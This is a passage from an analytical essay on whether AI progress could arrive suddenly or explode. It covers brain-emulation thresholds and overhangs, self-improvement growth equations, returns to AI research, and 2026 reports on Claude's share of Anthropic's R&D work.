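Szabo describes the history of automation well, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. A specialised machine works better when the job is narrow and unchanging. Many jobs are neither, and customers will pay for one system that can handle whatever comes up, as buyers of general-purpose language models now do. Szabo is right about physical limits, but they leave room for a lot of growth. Hutter agrees that the laws of physics probably rule out infinite growth, but adds that today's computers are so far from those limits that the world would be vastly different long before we reached them.

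Naam raises a related doubt, that each AI may improve on the last by a smaller amount. In Naam's example, the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team. The AI can then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, because 1.4 squared is roughly 2. The next gain is about 19%, the one after that is about 9%, and no AI in the series is ever more than twice as intelligent as the first. McDermott had warned Chalmers about such shrinking gains. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each gain to be at least a certain size, but accepted that a critic could still question whether the gains would stay that large.

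Naam's ceiling depends both on the squared difficulty and on his assumption that every generation has to do the same amount of design work from scratch. If each generation could add to the work of earlier ones, intelligence in his example would keep rising at a steady rate, with no ceiling but no explosion either. The outcome therefore depends on assumptions that nobody had measured when he was writing.

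His real-world example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those to design the next ones. Processor performance kept doubling, but each doubling took roughly the same time. This is good evidence that a machine can contribute to its own improvement without setting off an explosion. It is weaker evidence about AI that does the engineers' work, because Intel's engineers did not become twice as capable with each generation of chips.

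Naam also doubts that companies will build sentient AI, mostly for the reasons Stross gave in 2011. Those are sensible reasons not to build a machine with feelings, but Good's argument requires only a machine that can design machines well. Naam expects people to want an AI secretary that follows complex instructions without being sentient, and they could also want a non-sentient AI engineer.

Szabo and Naam support the objector better than the third premise does, because they give reasons why steady improvement might level off. Szabo also shares some of the objector's scorn, calling the singularity basically a religious idea. But both men's arguments are about where gradual improvement leads, and neither argument needs the premise that an unknown route must end in a sudden breakthrough.

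### Routes and dates

Asking for a route is much more reasonable when someone names a year. In 2012, Hutter described the optimists' belief that a single computer would match the brain's raw computing power in 20 to 30 years, and that software would "not lag far behind". The hardware forecast was based on a long record of computing power doubling about every year and a half, and on estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. The software forecast had no such record behind it, so a person who could not say how the software would improve had little basis for saying when it would be ready.

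Many people who expected a singularity already accepted this. When the poster in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* mentioned a schedule, another participant joked that more people on the forum believed in the God of the Bible than in Kurzweil's dates. People who doubted those dates could consistently think a singularity likely, have no detailed route in mind, and spread their expectations over a century or more. The objector has a good case against a confident prediction of 2045, but almost no case against this less specific view.

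Confident predictions that a singularity is far away also need support. Allen and Greaves believed that people at the end of this century would still be wondering whether it was near. AI Impacts replies that it is hard to tell from qualitative claims alone whether slow progress over a long distance will miss a particular date. Forecasters would need comparable measures of what brain science and AI have achieved and how fast each is advancing. They would also need to know what level is enough. They can measure network size and training time, but it was still a guess that a network the size of a human brain, trained for a human lifetime, would be enough.

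## How brain emulation could arrive suddenly from gradual progress

The objector prefers brain emulation because people can describe its steps. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described them at length in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop of neuroscientists, scanning specialists and computing experts. They call emulation a formidable problem, but one with a well-defined goal that engineers could apparently reach by extending current technology. They say AI, by contrast, has no clear measure of how far it is from success. Their argument is close to the objector's. But like the railway tunnel, a technology with known steps can still arrive suddenly. Emulation may be more prone to this than most technologies, because so much of its value depends on whichever piece engineers finish last.

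### From a preserved brain to a running program

A simulation reproduces some properties of a system. Sandberg and Bostrom use "emulation" for a model that reproduces all the relevant ones, including the internal causes of the system's behaviour. A program that predicted a woman's chess moves could be a good simulation of her play, but an emulation of her would have to arrive at the moves the way her brain does. It could probably also recall other things she remembers, such as her wedding.

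Scanning begins with preserving the brain and cutting it into pieces small enough for a microscope, while tracking where each nerve fibre continues across a cut. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly assume this destructive method, because scanning a living brain in the same detail looks much harder. The thinnest fibres can be 50 nanometres wide or less, so the workshop participants expected to need images with points 5 nanometres apart in two directions and 50 in the third. A brain of about 1.4 litres would require roughly 10²¹ points. At one byte per point, the images would fill a billion one-terabyte drives, so software would have to convert them into a more compact form.

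Translation turns the images into a model. Programs correct distortions, fill in missing data, trace every cell from slice to slice, and find each synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences another. They also estimate quantities that the images may not show directly, such as the strength of each synapse. The result is an inventory of the brain's parts, which programmers combine with rules for how each kind of part changes over time.

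Simulation means running that model. This takes enough memory to hold the brain's state, enough processing power to update it, and fast communication between processors. The emulation also needs a simulated body, and either simulated surroundings or a robot to act in real ones.

None of these jobs requires a theory of intelligence. Hanson made this argument against Allen and Greaves, and he told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that it would be enough to understand how each type of cell processes signals. Sandberg and Bostrom largely agree, but add that researchers will need some higher-level understanding to test their simulations and to know which data to collect.

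### How much detail a copy needs

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. Level 1 represents information much as classic AI programs did, without neurons. Level 4 models neurons that fire and connections that change. Level 5 adds the electrical state of cell membranes, and level 6 adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Higher levels add proteins, then single molecules, and finally quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll, the workshop participants mostly settled on levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might have to include the states or positions of protein complexes.

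Emulation can work at one of these levels only if the model can ignore the finer detail below it, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A programmer can emulate a computer by tracking its bits, without calculating the electric currents that carry them. But nobody can predict the large movements of turbulent water without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation may be infeasible if the brain is like turbulent water in this respect. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who thinks that a model would have to include molecules and that nobody will be able to build it.

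Coarse models of the brain need less computing power than fine ones but far more understanding, because researchers must discover what whole groups of neurons compute. Fine models rely on simpler and better-known physics, but the computing power they need rises steeply with the level of detail. The choice of level affects how suddenly emulation would arrive, because it helps determine whether researchers are waiting for faster computers or for new knowledge.

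### Why steady progress may have little to show

Suppose a team has excellent scans and a fast enough computer, but its rule for how synapses strengthen is slightly wrong. When the team emulates an accountant, the emulated brain activity collapses into noise within a simulated minute. The team may have done 95% of the work, but the emulation can't do any accounting, so no employer would pay for it. Correcting the rule might take a month and be no harder than a hundred earlier corrections, yet it would give the team an emulation that can do the accountant's job.

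This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in an input causes a large change in usefulness because the input crosses a critical level. Emulation has at least three such inputs: scanning, cell models and computing power. Each could improve by 30% a year for decades, but there would be no emulated workers until all three were good enough.

Sandberg and Bostrom appear to disagree when they write that the field has no obvious technology thresholds or bottlenecks, but they mean that researchers can work on several technologies at once instead of having to complete one before starting another. For example, better microscopes make image-processing software more useful, and better models create a demand for faster computers. Research can advance this way whether or not anyone can sell the result before the research is complete.

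Even before emulation works, a full list of the brain's parts would help neuroscientists, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect partial results to be useful in pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces. But a better pattern recogniser would not show how the economy would change once employers could copy an experienced engineer.

### Copying a finished design

In 2014, Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, gave a more general reason to expect a jump. She wrote in a comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* that technological progress is almost always fairly smooth, but that emulation might be an exception because people would in effect be "stealing" the technology instead of designing it. She compared this to an advanced civilisation keeping its nanotechnology locked up nearby. People's lock-picking tools might improve gradually without advancing their own nanotechnology,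 which would then leap ahead when somebody opened the lock.

Copying an engine shows why brain emulation might arrive suddenly. A company that designs its own engine usually builds poor ones first, and each gives some idea of how good the next will be. But if it copies a rival's engine part by part, it may go from a heap of metal to a first-rate engine in a day. The copy is good because of the rival's decades of work, so its quality could not have been predicted from the copier's own record. Brain emulation would similarly copy a design that evolution had already produced.

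Paul Christiano replied that there is a range of possibilities between learning from a brain and copying it in detail. Researchers who understood part of the brain might reduce the computing power that emulations need, reproduce particular human abilities, or find principles that help AI developers. AI might even surpass people in various fields before emulations were cheap enough to replace human workers. Grace accepted that there was a range, but she expected a jump across much of it, wherever much of the result still depended on copying the brain well. She suggested that a better comparison might be many locked boxes that people could fully understand only by combining enough skill at picking locks with enough knowledge of nanotechnology.

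Christiano guessed that emulation was particularly likely to cause a big jump, and that the jump could be huge if neuroscience remained very poor while imaging and computing became good enough. But he also thought a similar argument made emulation somewhat unlikely, because what people learned from brains along the way would speed up AI. So his reply bears mainly on which technology comes first. If researchers can use partial knowledge of the brain, AI may make emulation obsolete, as the LessWrong forecast described earlier predicts. Otherwise, emulation may come first, with little to prepare people for it.

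Another participant suggested that the jump would come from intelligence acting on itself, because people would be using human intelligence to work out how to run human intelligence on a computer. Grace answered that this feedback could speed up progress only after emulations existed and could help to make better ones. She was trying to explain the earlier leap in what people could do when the first good emulation arrived. She was right to separate that leap from the later feedback. As the previous section explained, a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original, so emulation could arrive in a jump and then improve slowly.

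Grace could not think of anything besides the brain that people try to reproduce by copying it carefully without understanding it, which she called "perhaps telling". Without other cases, nobody can check how often such copying leads to a sudden jump, or how often it works at all. The copying argument also does not apply to AI that people design themselves. Grace said it seemed strange that people also expect a jump there, "but for entirely different reasons".

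### Which technology is ready last

The order in which the technologies mature affects how much warning people get, a point the reading group's notes credit to Bostrom. Hanson compared the possible orders in *Bad Emulation Advance*, a response to news of an IBM simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, like the one Naam cites. He considered the news important but not good, because it brought forward the technology he wanted to come last.

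If computing power is the last technology to be ready, Hanson expects a gradual and fairly predictable transition. The first emulations would be expensive, and emulations would take over jobs slowly as their cost fell. Computing is also a large industry with many competing producers, so he worries less about one group having the technology to itself.

An invented example shows how much the order matters. Suppose scanning and cell models are already good enough, running one emulation for a year costs $10 million, and that cost halves every two years. At first, employers might emulate only a few people with extremely rare skills. The cost would take between six and seven halvings, or about 13 years, to fall to $100,000. Emulations could then compete on price with many professionals, who would have had 13 years' warning.

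| Years after emulation first costs $10 million | Cost of one emulation for a year | Emulations that $10 million would run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 1 |
| 7 | about $1 million | about 10 |
| 13 | about $100,000 | about 100 |
| 20 | about $10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 27 | about $1,000 | about 10,000 |

Now suppose that computers improve in the same way, but nobody has a working cell model until year 27. Until then, there are no emulated workers at any price. The first one costs about $1,000 a year, so an employer with $10 million can run about ten thousand. Cheap computing power was already available, but nobody could use it to run emulated workers without a cell model. A stock of resources that lies unused until a missing input arrives is called an overhang.

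The change would be somewhat less abrupt than the table suggests. The world's computers would already be in use, so a rush to run emulations would raise the price of computing power until manufacturers could build more. The first emulations might also be needlessly detailed because, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, early developers may not yet know which parts of the model they can leave out. The price could therefore start higher than the table shows and then fall faster as developers find out.

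Hanson thinks cell modelling would be the most dangerous technology to arrive last, because progress in it is harder to predict and could come in a burst of insight. The resulting transition might create large inequalities in economic and military power, both between rival teams and among the people whose jobs emulations took.

Scanning falls between the two. It advances fairly gradually, but Hanson notes that the industry is small enough that a surprise investment could make a large difference. A participant in the reading group gave the Human Genome Project as a precedent, saying that the researchers spent most of their time improving the technology and sequenced the largest share of the genome in the final year. The participant did not want to call this a jump, but someone who judged progress only by how much of the genome was finished would have badly misjudged how long the rest would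 take.

Scanning could also give a few people extraordinary influence. Once a team has scanned one person, it can copy the file as often as its computers allow. Hanson imagines billions or even trillions of copies of the first person scanned, which might fill most jobs before anyone has scanned a hundredth person. One of his readers asked why scanning was necessary, since a team with a sufficiently detailed model of the brain could simulate a baby instead. That might be possible, but the team would still need to know how to connect billions of cells, which a model of how cells behave does not specify. The simulated baby would also have to grow up and learn a trade before it could do skilled work, while a copy of a trained surgeon could start immediately.

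Computing power seems likely to be ready before the other technologies that brain emulation needs. That order produces an overhang, and it is not the one Hanson prefers. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that mass markets pay for better computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, while microscopy and computational neuroscience depend mostly on research budgets. Some of the other necessary work, such as handling large amounts of brain tissue and estimating how cells function from images of them, attracts few researchers and has little use outside emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom find progress there the hardest to forecast.

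The strongest consideration against a sudden arrival is the level of detail emulation might need. If it has to include the chemistry of every synapse, or even individual molecules, computing power may be the last requirement to be met, despite its head start. People who think such detail matters should therefore expect emulation to arrive later than others do, but also more gradually.

Late investment could shorten the last stage. Sandberg and Bostrom think large companies will probably want solid demonstrations before they fund the work. If they invest only after researchers have solved the basic problems, their money will go straight into enlarging projects that already work on a small scale. Extra money buys microscopes and computers fairly easily but is less effective at producing insights into neuroscience. A field could therefore spend thirty years on a small budget and then go from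 its first convincing demonstration to widespread use in a few years.

### Whether the first team would keep its lead

A sudden arrival would matter more if the first team could keep emulation to itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts mostly from a 2008 argument about whether AI could "foom", meaning improve its own abilities very quickly. The debate covered brain emulation as well as AI designed from scratch, in posts including Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" and Carl Shulman's "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff".

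In an earlier post in the series, Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor finish far ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when winning once helps a competitor win again, and when competitors start with very different resources. It tends to be smaller when information leaks, when rivals use the same standards, and when they own shares in one another. Hanson thinks farming and industry produced less unequal results than some earlier innovations, mainly because information had begun to leak much more easily, and he finds this encouraging. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added other factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

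A missing cell model fits the conditions for a large lead, because one crucial discovery would separate success from failure. But rivals would already have the scans and cheap computers, so one employee who took the discovery to a competitor could end the lead within weeks. Yudkowsky's addition favours the leader, because a team with ten thousand emulated neuroscientists could set them to work on making emulations cheaper and use the savings to run more neuroscientists. How long the lead lasted would depend on whether the secret leaked before that work produced results.

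### Whether preserved tissue holds enough information

Biologists who have worked with brain tissue have reason to doubt that the process could even begin. In the early 2010s, chemical preservatives took hundreds of milliseconds to act even on small specimens, and cells started to degenerate in that time. Extremely rapid freezing took about a tenth of a millisecond but preserved tissue well only within about 5 micrometres of the surface, and by a depth of 20 micrometres ice crystals were disrupting it. A human brain is more than 10 centimetres across. On this view, the scanner would record a dying brain and miss most of its chemistry because the preservatives had changed it.

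Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation requires researchers to preserve much larger volumes of tissue than usual, with far less tolerance for damage, and that existing methods are probably not good enough. They also list as an open question how much of a cell's function researchers can infer from electron microscope images, which reveal little about its chemical state.

But damage prevents emulation only if it destroys information that the emulation needs. Ion concentrations in a living neuron change from moment to moment, while a memory can last sixty years, so the memory cannot depend on any particular concentration. A scan might recover memories from tissue that has lost its momentary chemistry if they depend only on which cells connect and how strongly, but not if they also depend on delicate arrangements of molecules that every preservative destroys. To help settle this, Sandberg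 and Bostrom propose training a snail or an insect, scanning its brain, and testing whether the emulation still shows the trained response.

An emulation can run on faster hardware without disrupting the precise timing the brain depends on, because the program calculates the signal delays along with everything else. If the computer runs twice as fast, each signal takes half as long in real time but just as long as before in simulated time. Critics who make the weaker objection that faster hardware would ruin an emulation's timing are right that an emulated brain also needs a body and surroundings that keep pace with it, which adds to the work.

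Emulation by this method will never arrive if biologists don't solve the preservation problem, but the later they solve it, the larger the jump will be. In the invented example, every ten years of delay outside computing cuts the cost of running the first emulation by a factor of 32.

### Wiring maps and working emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish mapping a brain's connections from emulating the brain by listing levels of success. A list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines them are milestones, but none counts as an emulation. The lowest level of emulation is a model that produces typical brain activity, such as the patterns of sleep. A more successful emulation would show the full range of a species' behaviour and learn as its members do. An emulation of an individual would also have to keep most of that individual's memories and skills.

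The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published a complete map of its nervous system in 1986. The map showed which neurons could influence which others, but it wasn't enough to predict their activity. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote 22 years later, scientists still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically, probably because such small cells are difficult to study.

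Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* likewise treats the wiring diagram as only one requirement. It argues that a viable emulation must also model hormones and other systems that adjust the brain's activity, as well as certain cells that are not neurons. The same limit applies to maps of fly, zebrafish and mouse brains. Even a flawless map provides evidence about scanning and part of translation, but doesn't show whether anyone can make the mapped brain run.

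Unlike the worm's map, IBM's cat-sized simulation did not reproduce a real animal's wiring. Its network was only inspired by biology, so it could not have kept the memories of any particular cat. It was good evidence about computing power but little else. The map and the simulation can both be real achievements without bringing a working emulation of either animal much closer, because an emulation needs both an accurate map and a simulation that runs it.

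Working emulations of animals would give a much clearer warning. Sandberg and Bostrom expect researchers to start with worms, insects or snails and to continue through mice and larger mammals to people. An emulated mouse would earn almost nothing, so it would barely affect economic statistics, but it would prove that the whole process works on a mammal. People who followed the research would then have good reason to expect a human emulation, but the time left to prepare would again depend on what was still missing. If a human brain needs a thousand times as much computing power as a mouse's and the cost of computing halves every two years, it would take about 20 years for a human emulation to become as cheap as the first mouse emulation. If computing power were already plentiful, a well-funded team would mainly have to preserve and scan a larger brain, which might take only a few years.

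## How gradual improvement could produce explosive growth

Brain emulation could advance steadily for decades and still arrive suddenly. AI that helps to improve AI could instead grow explosively through small steps alone, a possibility the "magical Big Bang" objection does not account for. A one-line equation shows how this would work and when it would fail.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Suppose that a number, I, measures how capable an AI system is, and that the system does the work of improving itself. A simple rule for its rate of improvement is

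dI/dt = kI^p

where k sets the initial speed and p determines how much a better system speeds up the next improvement. When p is 1, doubling I doubles the rate of improvement. When p is 2, doubling I quadruples the rate, and when p is 0.5, doubling I raises it by only about 41%. Let I start at 1 and let k be 0.1 a year, so that in every case the system begins by improving at 10% a year.

| Level of I | Years to reach it if p = 0.5 | If p = 1 | If p = 2 |
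|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 36.6 | 20.8 | 8.75 |
| 16 | 60 | 27.7 | 9.4 |

With *p* at 1, every doubling takes about seven years, as it would for money at a fixed rate of interest. With *p* at 0.5, *I* keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last, with the first three taking about 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years. With *p* at 2, the first three take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so any number of them fits into ten years, and *I* goes to infinity at year 10, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

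Plotted day by day, the p = 2 curve shows no jump. After nine years, I is 10 and rising by about 0.25% a day. Five weeks before the end, it is 100 and rising by less than 3% a day. Although k and p stay constant throughout, the system gains more in the ninth year than in the first eight combined, which could be mistaken for the result of a recent breakthrough.

No real quantity becomes infinite. Any program needs some minimum number of operations to do a task, chips can perform only so many operations a second, and experiments take time. The equation describes a real system only while k and p stay roughly constant, and some limit will change them before year 10. But that limit may be very high. If growth followed the equation until I = 1,000, the equation would hold until about four days before year 10.

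I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not necessarily follow. The outcome depends on p, the percentage by which a 1% improvement in the technology speeds up further improvement. If p is below 1, the machine goes on designing better machines, but progress fizzles out. If p is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The paper calls this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserves "intelligence explosion" for the less realistic case in which abilities go to infinity in finite time.

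### Earlier accelerations of the world economy

Hanson's forecast that world output could soon double every week to a month comes from economic history, not from this equation. He divides the past into "growth modes," long periods in which output grew at a roughly steady rate. By his rough estimates, output doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging and every 900 years after they took up farming, and it now doubles every 15 years. Within each mode, growth resembles the p = 1 case, and moving to a new mode raises k.

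Farming therefore sped up growth about 250 times, and industry about 60 times. Hanson asks what would happen if a third transition followed the same pattern. The economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to about three weeks if growth sped up 250 times, or to three months if it sped up 60 times, so the earlier transitions support only the slower end of his forecast. Even at that end, an economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so it could not keep up that pace for long.

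The agricultural and industrial revolutions are a tiny sample from which to predict a third transition, but they are still useful evidence against the claim that growth could speed up this much only through a single inexplicable event. People domesticated plants and animals over thousands of years in several parts of the world, and the industrial revolution needed a great many inventions besides the steam engine.

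### Returns to AI research

To apply the equation to AI research, economists need to replace I with something they can measure. They often use software efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods have cut the computing power needed to train a system that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 since 2019.

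Suppose that AI systems do all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers, or better ones, so research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. Whether progress speeds up then depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If r is 2, efficiency doubles whenever the total effort so far grows by 41%. Each doubling takes 41% more work than the last, but twice as much research effort is available, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling took a year, all the later ones together would take less than two and a half years. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work as the one before, so even with twice the effort available, it takes twice as long.

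In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Every doubling takes the same time when r = 1, while successive doublings get faster when r is above 1 and slower when it is below 1. If r is only slightly above 1, the acceleration is gentle. At r = 1.2, for example, the doubling time falls by half only after six doublings, when the software is 64 times as efficient as at the start. In the earlier equation, p is 2 − 1/r.

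Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 by comparing two growth rates. Ho and others at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, estimate that software efficiency has roughly tripled every year. Research effort appears to have grown at about the same rate, since staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year.

Other estimates of software progress would move r well away from 1. If research effort tripled every year, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that efficiency grows 1.5- to 2.5-fold a year in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would put r between about 0.4 and 0.8. Ho's more recent estimate of tenfold a year for all stages would put it at about 2.1. At an r of 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last and progress soon becomes very slow, while an r of 2.1 leads to an explosion. This wide range supports the title of Ho's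 2026 article for Epoch, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the case for an explosion through software alone. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Houlden estimated an initial r of about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. Their central forecast is very fast but finite progress, because they assume that software efficiency has a ceiling.

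In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that perhaps only dozens of top researchers drive today's biggest advances, whereas a company with AI systems that were equally good at research could run thousands or millions of copies. He thinks capabilities could increase a thousandfold within a year. A study based on interviews with AI researchers, also cited by Transformer, estimated that progress would become two to 20 times faster.

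These forecasts assume that a million copies do about a million times as much useful research as one, or at least that more copies keep contributing more. Naam disputes this in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He thinks experiments with groups of AI agents suggest that extra agents help people get through many problems faster but add little on hard ones, and that the gain soon levels off.

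Naam's point could rule out acceleration even with r at 2. Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers adds only 41% to useful effort, because many of them try the same things. Each doubling of efficiency then takes as long as the last. But efficiency gains can also make AI researchers more capable instead of more numerous, and his evidence about today's agents is less relevant to that case. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like.

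### What could hold growth back

Thorstad's best-known objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The 18-fold increase in research effort is less discouraging than it sounds, because it amounts to just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over roughly the same four decades. That corresponds to an r of nearly 5. Since r already accounts for diminishing returns, they prevent an explosion only if they keep r at or below 1. Even with a higher r, growth does not explode unless the improved technology does the research, and better chips did not do the engineers' work.

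Thorstad's better argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains at tasks such as chess. Epoch finds a similar pattern for AI in general. Its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rises by about the same number of points each time computing power grows by a given factor. Whether steady gains are enough to produce explosive growth depends on how much each one speeds up research.

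#### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers still have to test their ideas. Epoch estimates that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and that experiments used the rest. If a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a week and it adds a million AI researchers, most of their ideas will have to wait to be tested.

More intelligent researchers could choose better experiments, but this helps only up to a point. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates researchers who sometimes pick the best available idea and otherwise pick at random. If a tenth of the ideas are good, a researcher who picks the best idea 90% of the time finds a good one in 91% of tests, compared with 19% for a researcher who does so 10% of the time. The first researcher therefore makes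 discoveries almost five times as fast. In this model the advantage could never exceed ninefold, however rare good ideas became, because each test takes both researchers the same amount of time.

Luuk aims this argument mainly at inventions that require physical experiments, and accepts that purely digital fields allow much faster trial and error. In AI research, better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so doubling efficiency may let the same chips run about twice as many experiments. This reply fails if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments that grow along with the largest AI systems. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

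A related worry is that better software may depend on bigger computers. Gundlach and colleagues found that recent improvements in training methods have helped large systems much more than small ones. In the extreme case, an improvement is useless until a developer has enough computing power to exploit it. AI abilities would then eventually stop rising if the stock of chips stayed fixed, however good the software became. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less worrying explanation. Developers expected their computers to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for methods other than those that work well at large scale. Nobody will know which explanation is right until someone makes a serious effort to improve AI with a fixed amount of computing power.

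The laboratory could also buy more chips. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power, which helps produce better AI. Davidson and three co-authors analyzed these loops in a 2026 working paper, and Cunningham and colleagues use their method to show that loops too weak to sustain acceleration separately may do so together. Suppose growth accelerates when the loops' combined strength exceeds 1. If the research loop had a strength of 0.6 and the investment loops added 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. This route would be slower than software improvement alone, since companies have to build factories, data centers and power stations, and local opposition can stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers cancelled at least 20 American data center projects after such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

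#### Tasks that resist automation

Speeding up part of a job helps less and less as the rest takes up more of the total time. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that human review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

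Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to produce "growth spurts." Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may speed up impressively for a while, but even if the improved process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

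*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples, because many observers think that agents contribute to research only by picking the low-hanging fruit. If they are right, agents would produce a temporary spurt of progress, though possibly a large one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks there is a lot of this fruit and that AI is unusually good at collecting it because it is so persistent.

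An explosion might also be limited to some of AI's abilities. Agents improve most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. If AI research depends most on such tasks, laboratories could build AI that keeps getting better at research without becoming equally good at management or nursing. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also challenges the common assumption that automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they point out that a narrow one could spread to other abilities. For example, a system built to raise test scores might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

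### How strong the loop is in late 2026

The loop already exists, and it developed in small steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff at first wrote all their own code, later copied short snippets from chatbots, and then used agents that could write and edit entire files.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, or AL4, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, but none has reached AL5. Anthropic compiled these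 figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform.

This change is strikingly fast, but the share of work AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only about 35% faster. Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI accelerates AI research. They suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of that research.

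OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, show a similar surge in use. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August. The increase is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but the chart measures spending rather than results.

#### Estimates of the threshold

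Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop can sustain itself. Judging by past systems, raising a model's score on Epoch's index by one point takes roughly 15% more computing power, or software that is 15% more efficient. With r at 1, each point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not been sustaining its own acceleration, and they consider the fourfold estimate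 very likely too high.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the fourfold gain came from one doubling over the first 12 points and another over the last four, each of the last four raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising. Two of them, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

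The survey figures may be the weakest part of the calculation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a response to an Anthropic risk report, warns that METR's own research shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) judges that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal.

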